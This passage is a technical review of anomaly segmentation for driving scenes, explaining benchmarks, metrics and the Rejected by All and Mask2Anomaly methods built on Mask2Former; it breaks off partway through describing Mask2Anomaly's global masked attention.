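# Finding unknown road objects with mask-classification networks: scoring what no known class claims

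## The task, the benchmarks and the network these methods start from

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car or sky. A driving system can use these labels to work out what lies ahead of the vehicle. Researchers commonly train networks for street scenes on Cityscapes, a dataset of images from European cities. Its 19 standard classes include person, bicycle, vegetation and traffic sign, but no animals. If a giraffe stands on the road, each of the giraffe's pixels still gets one of the 19 labels, because the network can output no others. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which a state-of-the-art network labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence.

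Anomaly segmentation is the task of marking such pixels as unknown. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) formally defines it as learning a function that takes an image and returns a map with one anomaly score per pixel. A fixed threshold then determines whether each pixel is marked as an anomaly. A good map has high scores over the whole giraffe, including its legs, and low scores on the road, the kerb and the trees behind it. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) count an object as an anomaly only if it fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a novel colour is not an anomaly.

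From 2022 onwards, four methods took up this task by building on Mask2Former, a network that segments images by regions instead of single pixels: Rejected by All, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and Maskomaly. Their shared basic idea is to mark as unknown any part of the image that no region of a known class covers. Newer work still builds on region-level scoring. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, also selects masks by their relation to the road and adds a filter based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

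### Scoring one pixel at a time

Earlier methods used per-pixel classification, in which the network computes a number, called a logit, for each known class at each pixel. The softmax function turns these logits, s_1 to s_K, into probabilities p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The simplest anomaly score, maximum softmax, is 1 − max_k p_k, so a pixel scores higher when its most likely class has a lower probability. The maximum-logit score uses the logits directly and is −max_k s_k. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) found that it works much better than maximum softmax for anomaly segmentation. The energy score, −log Σ_k exp(s_k), uses all the logits instead of only the largest.

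The softmax loses useful information because it discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes, pixels with logits (10, 2, 2) and (5, −3, −3) both get a top probability of 0.999, because the gaps between the logits are the same. The maximum-logit score, which is the negative of the largest logit, is −10 for the first pixel and −5 for the second, and the energy score gives almost the same values. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports an example from an image classifier in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

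Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, found that the typical range of the maximum logit differs between predicted classes, so an unknown object labelled as road can have a higher maximum logit than a real train. They correct for this by subtracting the predicted class's mean maximum logit and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on the training images.

None of these scores requires examples of unknown objects. Outlier exposure adds objects from another dataset to training as stand-ins for unknown objects, and the loss pushes their anomaly scores up. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces PEBAL, a method that cuts objects out of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and pastes them into Cityscapes images. It then fine-tunes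 the network's final block so that the energy is low on normal pixels and high on pasted ones, and adds an anomaly class whose penalty shrinks where the energy is high. Some earlier work trained on whole COCO images, but pasting has the advantage of placing the outlier in the middle of a normal street.

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) also train on pasted objects in *DenseHybrid*. They add an output for the probability P_out that a pixel is an outlier, and score the pixel by log P_out − log Σ_k exp(s_k). The second term is the energy again, which they interpret as a measure of how unlikely the pixel is under the training data. It is known that a classifier trained on pasted objects can misclassify objects unlike them, and that a likelihood model can rate some outliers as more likely than normal data. Combining the two terms is meant to reduce both problems.

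Outlier exposure can also worsen the segmentation of known classes. The usual measure of this segmentation is mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over those classes. In the Fishyscapes leaderboard results that Jung and colleagues reprint, a network trained to treat the unlabelled "void" pixels of Cityscapes as outliers has an mIoU of 70.4, against 80.3 for the network used for the plain softmax score. Tian and colleagues fine-tune only the last block partly to avoid such a loss.

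All these methods score each pixel separately. The network uses the pixel's surroundings, but a typical per-pixel loss does not group neighbouring pixels into objects, so the score can jump from one pixel to the next and produce a speckled map. Borders between known classes also cause false alarms. Where road meets pavement, the probability often splits between the two labels. If each gets 0.5, maximum softmax gives an anomaly score of 0.5, whereas a giraffe labelled as a person with probability 0.9 gets only 0.1. A threshold low enough to detect the giraffe therefore also flags the kerb.

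The usual fix was to clean the map afterwards. Jung and colleagues replace the scores in a band along each predicted border with values from just outside it, then blur the map to remove stray pixels. PEBAL adds a loss term that penalises differences between neighbouring energies, and it also blurs the final map. But Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), who introduced Rejected by All in *RbA*, show examples in which both PEBAL and DenseHybrid still produce noisy maps, and they attribute the noise to per-pixel classification itself.

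### Mask2Former, step by step

Mask classification separates the task of dividing an image into regions from the task of naming each region, which per-pixel networks do at once. Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov (2021) presented this approach in *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation*, using a network called MaskFormer. Cheng, Misra and colleagues (2021) developed MaskFormer into Mask2Former in *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*.

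The backbone, a pretrained network such as ResNet-50 or Swin-B, first turns an image into coarse feature maps. The pixel decoder then refines and enlarges these, producing maps at 1/32, 1/16 and 1/8 of the image's resolution and a finer one at 1/4 that holds a feature vector for each location.

The transformer decoder comes next and has 100 queries and nine layers by default. A query is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image. Each layer updates it with information from the other queries and from one of the three coarser feature maps, taken in turn. Mask2Former's main novelty is masked attention, in which a query gathers features only from locations where its own mask from the previous layer exceeds 0.5, instead of from the whole image. Without masked attention, mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, fell from 47.2 to 45.5.

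Each finished query n yields two outputs. A small network turns the query into a mask vector, and the dot product of this vector with the features at pixel x, passed through a sigmoid, gives a mask value M_n(x) between 0 and 1. A linear layer followed by a softmax gives the class probabilities P_n(k) for the 19 known classes and a twentieth label, the no-object class ∅. A query's twenty probabilities must sum to one, but the 100 mask values at a pixel need not, because the sigmoid is applied to each mask separately. A pixel can therefore lie in several masks or in none.

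Training needs a rule for pairing queries with true regions. In semantic segmentation, each class present in the image has one true mask, which contains all the pixels of that class. For every pair of query and true mask, the procedure computes a penalty equal to −P_n(c) plus a measure of the mismatch between the two masks, where c is the class of the true mask. It then picks the one-to-one matching with the lowest total penalty. Losses on both outputs of each matched query move its label towards c and its mask towards the true region.

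An image can contain at most 19 of these masks, so at least 81 of the 100 queries are unmatched. Their target label is no-object, and their masks do not contribute to the loss. Their class loss has a weight of 0.1, compared with 2.0 for matched queries. The no-object class therefore begins as a label for leftover queries. Ordinary training on Cityscapes is not designed to link it to unfamiliar objects, so any such link at test time is a by-product.

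To get from regions back to pixels, the network combines the two outputs into a score for each known class k at each pixel x:

L_k(x) = Σ_n P_n(k) · M_n(x), with the sum running over all queries n.

The segmentation map shows the known class with the highest L_k(x) at each pixel. This comparison excludes the no-object class because standard segmentation requires a label for every pixel. A pixel on a giraffe still gets a known-class label even if all 19 scores are close to zero, and the map doesn't show how low the scores were.

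Adding up the scores over the known classes shows when this happens. Since the probabilities of a query sum to one,

Σ_k L_k(x) = Σ_n (1 − P_n(∅)) · M_n(x).

Each query's term is a product, so the total is low only if every term has at least one small factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road pixel lies in one mask with M = 0.98 and that the mask's query gives road a probability of 0.97. Then L_road(x) is about 0.95. A pixel on the giraffe can get a low total in two ways. First, no mask may cover it. If ten queries have known-class labels and each has a mask value of 0.005 there, they add at most 0.05 in total. Second, a mask may cover the animal with M = 0.95, but its query may give no-object a probability of 0.96. The known classes then share the remaining 0.04, so the mask contributes only 0.038.

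A score built from L_k(x) alone cannot distinguish these two cases, although the network has already outlined the object in the second. A mask can also cover the giraffe while the mask's query gives the class "person" a probability of 0.9. The class score is then high, and the giraffe is wrongly treated as known. The scores are also not strictly probabilities, since overlapping masks can push their sum above one.

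In ordinary segmentation, Cheng and colleagues found that MaskFormer performed on a par with per-pixel networks on Cityscapes and better than them on datasets with many more classes. Mask2Former also has an acknowledged weakness with small objects. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its average precision on COCO instance segmentation was 23.4 for small objects and 64.8 for large ones. This is a concern for road hazards, many of which cover a tiny part of the image.

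### The test sets

Papers on these methods repeatedly use five test sets. The counts below come from the papers that introduced the sets. The last column gives unknown pixels as a share of all evaluated pixels, calculated from the pixel figures reported by Chan and colleagues and by Blum and colleagues.

| Test set | Images | Unknown objects | Unknown share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Real, anywhere in the image | 14.4% |
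| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | Real, on the road ahead | 0.3% |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | Real, on or near the road | Not reported |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 validation, 275 test | Real, mostly very small | 0.3% (validation) |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 validation, 1,000 test | Pasted into Cityscapes images | 2.4% |

The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan consists of web images from around the world, each showing a different scene. They contain 26 types of unknown object, including animals and unfamiliar vehicles. Anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes is labeled normal, and anything that clearly fits none of them is labeled an anomaly. Ambiguous regions and things of little interest, such as mountains or street lights, go into a void class that is excluded from evaluation.

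In the obstacle track, everything outside the road is void. The track's 31 object types include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and an object covers on average 0.10% of the image, against 4.12% in the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues took 222 images themselves and added 105 from an earlier dataset, for a total of 327. They kept a further 85 images, shot at night or in extreme weather, as a separate set and left them out of their experiments. Nayal and colleagues give the size of the track as 412 images, which equals the 327 plus these 85. The labels of both tracks are private, and researchers send their predictions to a server for scoring.

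Road Anomaly predates the anomaly track, which reuses some of its images. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) collected the images online for *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*. The images show animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment, and all are 1280 × 720 pixels. The labels are public.

Fishyscapes is closer to the training data. For the Static set, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo dataset, into Cityscapes validation images. They used only classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cow, sofa and aeroplane, and added synthetic fog to some of the backgrounds. The Lost and Found set shows real objects in housing areas, industrial streets and car parks, recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues removed the original Lost and Found sequences in which children or bicycles were labelled as hazards, because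 Cityscapes has classes that cover both.

When objects are pasted into images, a method can learn to detect the pasting. Testing on the real images partly guards against this, but their variety is limited. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) finds existing benchmarks too narrow in weather, driving scenes and types of object, and proposes a broader one, ComsAmy.

### The metrics

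Average precision (AP) measures how well the scores rank unknown pixels above normal ones. At any threshold, recall is the share of unknown pixels that score above it, and precision is the share of pixels scoring above it that are unknown. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from the highest score.

Suppose ten pixels, three of them unknown, are ranked in this order: unknown, normal, unknown, normal, normal, unknown, then four normal ones. Precision is 1/1 at the first unknown pixel, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. AP is the mean of these, (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72, which papers report as 72%. On a large dataset, a random ranking gets an AP close to the percentage of unknown pixels, about 14% on the anomaly track but only 0.3% on the obstacle track. The same AP is therefore harder to reach on the obstacle track.

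FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that score above the threshold needed to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. The example has only three unknown pixels, so the threshold must catch all three. That means lowering it to the sixth pixel, which puts three of the seven normal pixels above it and gives an FPR95 of 43%. Because the lowest-scored unknown pixels set the threshold, a few missed objects can raise FPR95 sharply. Even a small percentage can cover a large area, since 10% of a two-megapixel street image is 200,000 pixels.

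Both metrics are computed over pixels, so one cow near the camera can affect the score more than a dozen distant boxes. Component F1 counts objects instead. Chan and colleagues' default procedure first picks the threshold that best balances pixel precision and recall on the test labels, which a vehicle on the road would not have. It then groups adjacent flagged pixels into components and drops those smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track or 50 on the obstacle track.

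A true object then counts as found if its overlap with the predicted components that touch it exceeds a limit τ. The overlap is intersection over union, adjusted so that a prediction covering two neighbouring objects is not penalised for it. A predicted component is a false alarm if the share of its area that lies on true objects is τ or less. With TP for objects found, FN for objects missed and FP for false alarms,

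F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP).

The headline figure is the average of F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75.

The benchmark's first results show how much the object count adds. At τ = 0.5 on the anomaly track, maximum softmax found 29 of 262 true components and raised 714 false alarms, even after the removal of small specks, which gives an F1 of 5.8%. The strongest entrant in that comparison was a per-pixel network with outlier exposure, trained to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on outlier pixels. It found 147 components with 421 false alarms, an F1 of 35.4%. Here are the overall figures for the two methods, in percent:

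| Method and track | AP | FPR95 | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, anomaly track | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 |
| Maximised entropy, anomaly track | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 |
| Maximum softmax, obstacle track | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Maximised entropy, obstacle track | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

By 2021, a per-pixel method with outlier exposure could rank pixels well on both tracks. Methods were much worse at turning such a ranking into whole objects with few false alarms, especially on the anomaly track.

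## Rejected by All: treating each known class as a separate yes-or-no test

At a pixel that no known-class region covers, all of Mask2Former's class scores L_k(x) are close to zero. Rejected by All (RbA) adds up these scores and reverses the sign to get an anomaly score. Nayal and colleagues justify the sum by claiming that Mask2Former behaves like 19 separate yes-or-no tests, one for each known class, and that an unknown object is anything that fails all of them.

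### One query for each class

A softmax classifier gives the known classes probabilities that sum to one at every pixel, even when the pixel shows none of them. A one-vs-all classifier tests for a single class, such as car. Nineteen such classifiers can all return "no" for the same pixel, as detecting an unknown object requires.

Mask2Former's training gives some reason to expect this behaviour. The losses move a matched query closer to its class, so the same query is likely to be matched to that class again in the next image. Once a query is regularly matched to cars, its mask loss trains it on a yes-or-no task: output values near 1 on car pixels and near 0 everywhere else.

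Nayal and colleagues checked whether queries specialise. They trained the network on Cityscapes and ran it on the validation images of BDD100K, a different driving dataset. They then counted how often each of the 100 queries predicted each class with high confidence, for example above 98%. For every known class, a single query made most of the confident predictions.

They then tested whether a specialised query can work alone. To segment cars, for instance, they removed every query except the car query and measured the overlap between its mask and the true car pixels in Cityscapes. They did this in two ways:

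- In hard masking, they removed the other queries before the transformer decoder, so the remaining query could use only the image features.
- In soft masking, they removed the others after the decoder, so the queries could still exchange information but only one of them produced an output.

For most classes, the lone query did about as well as the full network. The overlap dropped only for rare classes such as train, truck and bus, and it dropped slightly less with soft masking. Nayal and colleagues conclude that the queries for rare classes rely on other queries.

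These experiments show that a query can find its own class without help, but not that it rejects objects absent from its training, which is what matters for anomaly segmentation. During training, the car query had to exclude roads, trees and people, but there were no animals or boats to exclude. The evidence for rejection therefore has to come from the anomaly benchmarks. The exceptions are mostly large vehicles, which weakens the argument a little because many unknown objects on roads are unusual vehicles that look like them.

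Work before RbA also used yes-or-no classifiers for this task, but trained them explicitly alongside an ordinary classifier and used their outputs to correct that classifier's probabilities. The anomaly score was the negative of the largest corrected probability. Nayal and colleagues instead use the yes-or-no behaviour they find already present in Mask2Former, and build the score from all the classes.

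### From nineteen tests to one score

The first step is to turn each class score into something like a probability. RbA uses the hyperbolic tangent:

p_k(x) = tanh(L_k(x)), where tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z).

The class scores are never negative, since they are sums of products of probabilities and mask values. Tanh maps a score of 0 to 0 and a score of 1 to 0.76, and it approaches 1 for large scores. The more common logistic function would map a score of 0 to 0.5, so its outputs would all be at least 0.5.

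The second step assumes that every pixel belongs to exactly one of K + 1 classes, the K known ones and one for everything else. If the classes exclude each other, the probability of "any known class" is the sum of the separate probabilities. What remains is the probability that the pixel is unknown:

p(unknown | x) = 1 − Σ_k tanh(L_k(x)).

The constant 1 is the same for every pixel and has no effect on their order. Dropping it gives the anomaly score:

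RbA(x) = −Σ_k tanh(L_k(x)).

The highest possible score is 0, for a pixel where every known class scores zero. The score falls as the known-class scores rise.

For small z, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so at weakly covered pixels RbA is roughly the negative of the total known-class score. RbA is therefore high on a giraffe if no mask covers it or if the mask covering it has the no-object label.

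The derivation is not valid as a statement about probabilities, because the tanh terms can sum to more than 1. If two classes each have a score of 0.6, their terms are about 0.54 each and add up to 1.07, which would make the probability of "unknown" −0.07. The formula can also make this probability too high. A pixel with a score of 1 for road and 0 for everything else is as clearly known as a pixel can normally be, yet the formula gives it a 24% chance of being unknown.

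The two steps also rest on different assumptions. Nayal and colleagues use the independence of the queries to justify a separate probability for each class, then use mutual exclusion to justify adding these probabilities. If the tests were independent, the probability of failing all of them would be the product Π_k (1 − p_k(x)). This product nearly equals one minus the sum when all the p_k are small, but they can differ a lot when two classes both have middling scores.

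RbA is therefore best understood as a way of ranking pixels. AP and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so the flaws in the derivation do not affect the benchmark results. But an engineer cannot set a threshold that corresponds to, say, a 90% probability that a pixel is unknown.

### Four pixels compared

Adding the terms has a large effect on which pixels get flagged. The table below compares RbA with the maximum-logit and energy scores in an invented example with three known classes (car, truck and road). All three scores are calculated from the same class scores. A higher (less negative) number means the pixel looks more anomalous.

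| Pixel | Class scores (car, truck, road) | Maximum logit | Energy | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear known pixel, on a car | (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 | −1.55 | −0.76 |
| Border between car and road | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | −0.50 | −1.46 | −0.92 |
| Unknown object | (0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | −0.05 | −1.13 | −0.10 |
| Tractor, split between car and truck | (0.5, 0.4, 0) | −0.50 | −1.42 | −0.84 |

All three scores rank the unknown object highest, but they treat the border pixel differently. Maximum logit uses only the largest class score, which is half as large at the border as on the car. It therefore ranks the border pixel between the clear known pixel and the unknown one, and a low enough threshold flags it. The energy score also ranks the border pixel above the clear known pixel, but by a smaller margin.

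RbA applies tanh to each score of 0.5 and adds the results. Since tanh(0.5) is 0.46, the border pixel's sum is 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the pixel in the middle of the car, so RbA scores the border pixel as more familiar. This happens because tanh flattens out as its input grows, so two scores of 0.5 count for more than one score of 1. Without tanh, both pixels would have a sum of 1.

The tractor's two middling scores add up to 0.84, so RbA also ranks it as more familiar than the clear known pixel. Any threshold low enough to flag the tractor would also flag the car. With maximum logit, a threshold of −0.6 would flag the tractor but not the car, though it would also raise a false alarm along the border. Summing the scores removes that false alarm but also makes RbA miss the tractor. Nayal and colleagues list tractors among the objects that RbA misses.

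The product rule would have given a different order. It puts the probability of "unknown" at 0.24 for the clear known pixel, 0.29 for the border, 0.33 for the tractor and 0.90 for the unknown object. The tractor would then rank above the car, although only slightly. So the tractor is hidden because of the exclusion assumption, not because each class is tested separately.

The network has information that could distinguish the border from the tractor. At a border, the two masks typically both have values near 0.5, while each query assigns a high probability to one class. On the tractor, a single mask might have a high value at the pixel while its query splits its class probability between car and truck. The class score L_k(x) multiplies the mask value by the class probability, so this difference is lost before RbA sums the scores.

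To see which patterns occur in practice, Nayal and colleagues took the 19 class scores at each pixel and grouped pixels with similar scores, using k-means clustering. They describe four patterns:

- At pixels well inside a known region, one class has a high score.
- On unknown objects, all the scores are extremely low, in the order of 0.0001 in their example.
- At borders, two classes have moderate scores.
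- In ambiguous background regions, several classes have weak scores.

Maximum logit and energy tend to confuse the last two patterns with unknown objects, and RbA is designed to prevent this. In the example images, RbA's maps have lower scores along borders than those of PEBAL and DenseHybrid, even when all three use Mask2Former. However, the clustering only shows that the four patterns exist and doesn't measure how many unknown objects fall into the last one, where the sum makes detection harder.

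### Tuning with pasted objects

RbA works on a network that has seen only Cityscapes. Nayal and colleagues also offer a second version, which uses outlier exposure to lower the known-class scores on unfamiliar objects. They paste COCO objects into Cityscapes images, as PEBAL does, and add this loss to the network's usual ones:

L_RbA = Σ_x (max(0, α − RbA(x)))², with the sum running over the pixels of pasted objects.

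This is a squared hinge loss. It penalises a score only while it is below a chosen limit, here α, and squaring makes the penalty grow faster for scores far below that limit. Since −RbA(x) equals the tanh sum S(x), the penalty is max(0, α + S(x))², and training reduces it by lowering S(x). The usual segmentation losses still apply, which keeps the network from lowering its class scores everywhere.

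Nayal and colleagues set α to 5, but RbA can never exceed 0, so no pixel can reach the limit. The "max" in the formula therefore has no effect, and the penalty is simply (5 + S(x))². Even a pasted pixel with S(x) = 0 has a penalty of 25. The loss always pushes S(x) down with a force proportional to 5 + S(x), which rises only from 5 to 6 as S(x) goes from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the force would shrink to zero as S(x) approached zero.

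The exact value of α matters little. Averaged over five runs on Road Anomaly, AP was 84.3 with α = 0, 85.2 with α = 5 and 85.6 with α = 10. FPR95 fell from 9.1 at α = 0 to about 7 at both higher values.

A comparison of loss functions gives only weak evidence that the hinge itself brings any benefit. Nayal and colleagues report an AP of 85.4 on Road Anomaly for the squared hinge loss and 80.7 for a mean squared error that pulls RbA(x) towards 5, with FPR95 values of 6.9 and 15.8 respectively. Yet the formula they give for the second loss, (RbA(x) − 5)², equals the squared hinge loss for every score that RbA can take. Their repeated runs vary by only about 0.1 points of AP, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and some detail of the training probably differed between the two cases.

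The tuning changes only the three-layer network that turns a query into a mask vector and the linear layer that gives the query its class probabilities. Together they hold 0.21% of the network's parameters. Everything that extracts features from the image stays fixed, so the tuning can change how the network uses its features to draw and label masks, but it cannot add new features.

Nayal and colleagues took the pasted objects from 300 COCO images. They removed all images containing Cityscapes classes, drew the 300 at random from the roughly 40,000 left, and used the same 300 throughout. PEBAL draws 300 new images in every pass through the training data. In RbA, each training image has a 10% chance of receiving a pasted object. This training takes 2,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for the original training on Cityscapes. With 16 images per step, RbA pastes an object about 3,200 times, or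 roughly 11 times for each COCO image.

Tuning more of the network does not always improve results. The next table gives Nayal and colleagues' results from applying the same loss to larger parts of it. The first row gives the figures before any tuning.

| Part tuned | Share of parameters | mIoU on Cityscapes | Road Anomaly AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
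| None | 0% | 82.25 | 78.45 / 11.83 | 60.96 / 10.63 |
| Mask and class layers | 0.21% | 82.20 | 85.42 / 6.92 | 70.81 / 6.30 |
| Transformer decoder | 1.93% | 80.24 | 85.08 / 10.18 | 72.6 / 5.51 |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 81.59 | 75.83 / 10.51 | 69.8 / 6.77 |
| Whole network | 100% | 80.81 | 76.00 / 9.50 | 73.88 / 6.02 |

Tuning the whole network gave the best AP on Fishyscapes, but on Road Anomaly it gave a lower AP than no tuning. This may be because Fishyscapes images look much like the Cityscapes images used for pasting, while Road Anomaly images come from many different places. A fully tuned network may learn what is unusual in a Cityscapes street and become less able to handle other roads.

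Light tuning also limits the harm outlier exposure can do to the known classes, a risk that *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (2025) points out too. Nayal and colleagues report a drop in mIoU from 82.25 to 82.20. Zeng and Tomite (2024), in *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, give 81.93 for the tuned network, which would still be a loss of only 0.32 points.

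The result depends on how much the network trains on pasted objects. When Nayal and colleagues raised the chance of pasting an object from 10% to 40%, mIoU fell to 81.27 and AP on Road Anomaly fell slightly, from 85.5 to 85.0. AP also declined with longer tuning, after peaking at 2,000 to 3,000 steps. The pasted objects come from only 300 images, so the network may start to learn those particular objects.

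### Why one decoder layer beats nine

RbA uses one transformer decoder layer instead of the usual nine. Nayal and colleagues trained versions with one, four, seven and nine layers and found that more layers improved segmentation of the known classes (higher mIoU) but worsened detection of unknown objects on Road Anomaly (lower AP and higher FPR95).

To find the cause, Nayal and colleagues compared the mask and classification losses on the Cityscapes validation images. Adding layers made the masks more accurate but the class labels less accurate, so the higher mIoU came from better outlines. They also repeated the hard-masking experiment at each depth and found that specialised queries did worse on their own in deeper networks. They conclude that detecting unknown objects depends more on reliable labels than on precise outlines.

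This fits the idea of separate tests. Queries exchange information in each decoder layer, so they have more opportunity to become dependent on one another with nine layers than with one. If RbA relies on each query detecting its own class independently, a shallow decoder should suit it.

However, the experiment changes both how much the queries interact and which feature maps they read. With one layer, the queries read only one of the three maps, the coarsest according to Nayal and colleagues, while with four layers they read all three. Some of the difference between one layer and four could therefore come from the feature maps rather than the interaction. A test with one layer's worth of interaction and all three maps would separate the two explanations.

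Nayal and colleagues also varied the number of queries, up to the default of 100. More queries gave a higher AP on both Road Anomaly, which has large objects, and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which has small ones. About 19 queries would be enough if each class needed only its own, but Nayal and colleagues accept that the remaining queries still contribute, especially to rare classes. Treating the network as 19 independent tests is therefore an approximation, and the score works best on a network that departs from it to some extent.

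### Results

These are the main results from 2023, all with the Swin-B backbone and one decoder layer. The Fishyscapes figures are for the validation set.

| Test set | AP without outlier exposure | FPR95 without | AP with outlier exposure | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 86.1 | 15.9 | 90.9 | 11.6 |
| Obstacle track | 87.8 | 3.3 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| Road Anomaly | 78.45 | 11.83 | 85.42 | 6.92 |
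| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 60.96 | 10.63 | 70.81 | 6.30 |

The version of RbA without outlier exposure had a higher AP on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks than every earlier method in Nayal and colleagues' comparison, including those trained on stand-in objects. The margins over the best of these were small, at 0.6 points on the anomaly track and 0.7 on the obstacle track, but this version used only ordinary training on Cityscapes.

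Outlier exposure then improved every figure in the table. The gains were large on the obstacle track, where objects are small. FPR95 fell from 3.3% to 0.5%, and mean component F1 rose from 50.4 to 60.9. On the anomaly track, F1 rose less, from 42.0 to 46.8.

RbA did not lead on every measure. DenseHybrid had a lower FPR95 than even the tuned RbA on both tracks, at 9.8 and 0.2. On the anomaly track, the untuned RbA had a high AP but detected whole objects less well than ObsNet, with a component F1 of 42.0 against 45.1. ObsNet adds a second network and uses no outlier data.

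RbA's lead also varied widely between test sets. On Road Anomaly, tuned RbA scored 85.42 and the original PEBAL scored 44.41. On Fishyscapes the scores were much closer, at 70.81 and 64.43, and the FPR95 values were almost equal. The lead was largest on images that look least like Cityscapes, and it depends heavily on the choice of backbone.

Nayal and colleagues used Road Anomaly to compare decoder depths, values of α, numbers of training steps and pasting rates, then reported their main results on the same 60 images. Choosing settings this way tends to make the final figures look a little too good. The two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks are a stricter test because their labels are private, although the anomaly track shares images with Road Anomaly.

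More training data for the known classes also helped. *Supplementary Material for "RbA"* (2023) describes networks trained on both Cityscapes and Mapillary, another street dataset, after converting Mapillary's labels to the Cityscapes classes. With Swin-B, AP on the anomaly track reached 94.46 and FPR95 fell to 4.60. On the obstacle track, AP was 93.68 and FPR95 was 0.15. Swin-L, a larger backbone, performed about the same on the anomaly track, with an AP of 93.78.

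Nayal and colleagues take this as a sign that RbA improves as the network gets better at segmenting known classes. That doesn't hold as a general rule, because in their own decoder experiment extra layers improved the known classes but made the detection of unknown objects worse. Both results would make sense if RbA benefits from more varied examples of roads and cars but not from sharper outlines. A method based on rejection gives false alarms whenever it rejects something known, such as a road surface unlike any in Cityscapes, and more varied examples should reduce these errors.

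The final version of the paper also tests RbA outside road scenes. Nayal and colleagues removed 20% of COCO's object classes from the training labels, trained Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone on the rest, and then looked for objects of the removed classes. They smoothed the RbA map slightly and treated each connected patch as one unknown object. They measured panoptic quality, which multiplies a score for finding objects by a score for outlining them. RbA reached 24.8 on the unknown classes, compared with 11.3 for an earlier method called EOSPN. Most of the gain came from finding more objects. That score rose from 15.3 to 31.4, while the outlining score rose from 73.8 to 79.2. The network also scored higher on the known classes, 47.0 against 37.4, so part of the improvement may be due to Mask2Former rather than the RbA score.

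Zeng and Tomite later improved on the 2023 results by adding a step to the tuned RbA network, which they left unchanged. Before the network computes its masks, the step replaces each pixel's features with a weighted average of features from similar pixels. On the anomaly track, AP rose only from 90.9 to 92.0, but mean component F1 rose from 46.8 to 58.4. On the obstacle track, F1 rose from 60.9 to 69.9. Almost all of the F1 gains came from predicted components that matched true objects more closely, while the share of each true object that the method covered hardly changed. RbA's maps must therefore still have contained many stray or badly shaped patches, despite the smoother output that mask classification provides. The added step also cut the speed on Road Anomaly from 11 images per second to 2 on a workstation graphics card.

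In *Dual-Stream Adapters for Open-Set Segmentation*, Rai and colleagues keep the backbone fixed and train small added modules. In their summary comparison, the largest version of their method has an AP of 86.4 and an FPR95 of 8.7, compared with 78.7 and 10.3 for RbA.

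## Mask2Anomaly: changing the network so that it notices unknown objects

Nayal and colleagues left Mask2Former's design almost unchanged and found that a new score worked on a Swin-B network. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) tested a simple score on a standard Mask2Former with the smaller ResNet-50 backbone, and it performed poorly. On the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP was 10.60 and FPR95 was 89.35, close to the roughly 95 that random scores would give. Catching 95% of the unknown pixels therefore meant wrongly flagging about 89% of the others. The team concluded that the network itself had to change and named its modified version Mask2Anomaly.

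Their score applies the maximum-softmax idea to Mask2Former's class scores:

A(x) = 1 − max_k L_k(x).

Mask2Anomaly's score ranks pixels in the same order as the maximum-logit score, so it also tends to raise false alarms at borders between known classes. RbA reduces these false alarms by summing the class scores, while Mask2Anomaly keeps the maximum and deals with them in other ways.

Mask2Anomaly changes how the standard network's queries attend to the image, uses pasted objects in training, and cleans the anomaly map with a final filter.

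### Attention to the background

Mask2Former's masked attention limits each query to the region its mask covered in the previous layer. Rai and colleagues argue that this hides useful information, because unknown objects often lie outside those regions. They show an image in which the standard network misses such an object.

Masked attention updates the queries as follows:

X_out = softmax(F + QKᵀ)V + X_in.

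X_in contains the query vectors from the previous layer, and Q is a learned linear transformation of them. K and V are learned transformations of the image features. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each location. F is 0 where the query's previous mask is at least 0.5 and −∞ everywhere else. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of 0, so locations outside the mask contribute nothing.

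Global masked attention adds a second term for those locations:

X_out = softmax(F + QKᵀ)V + softmax(B + QKᵀ)V + X_in.

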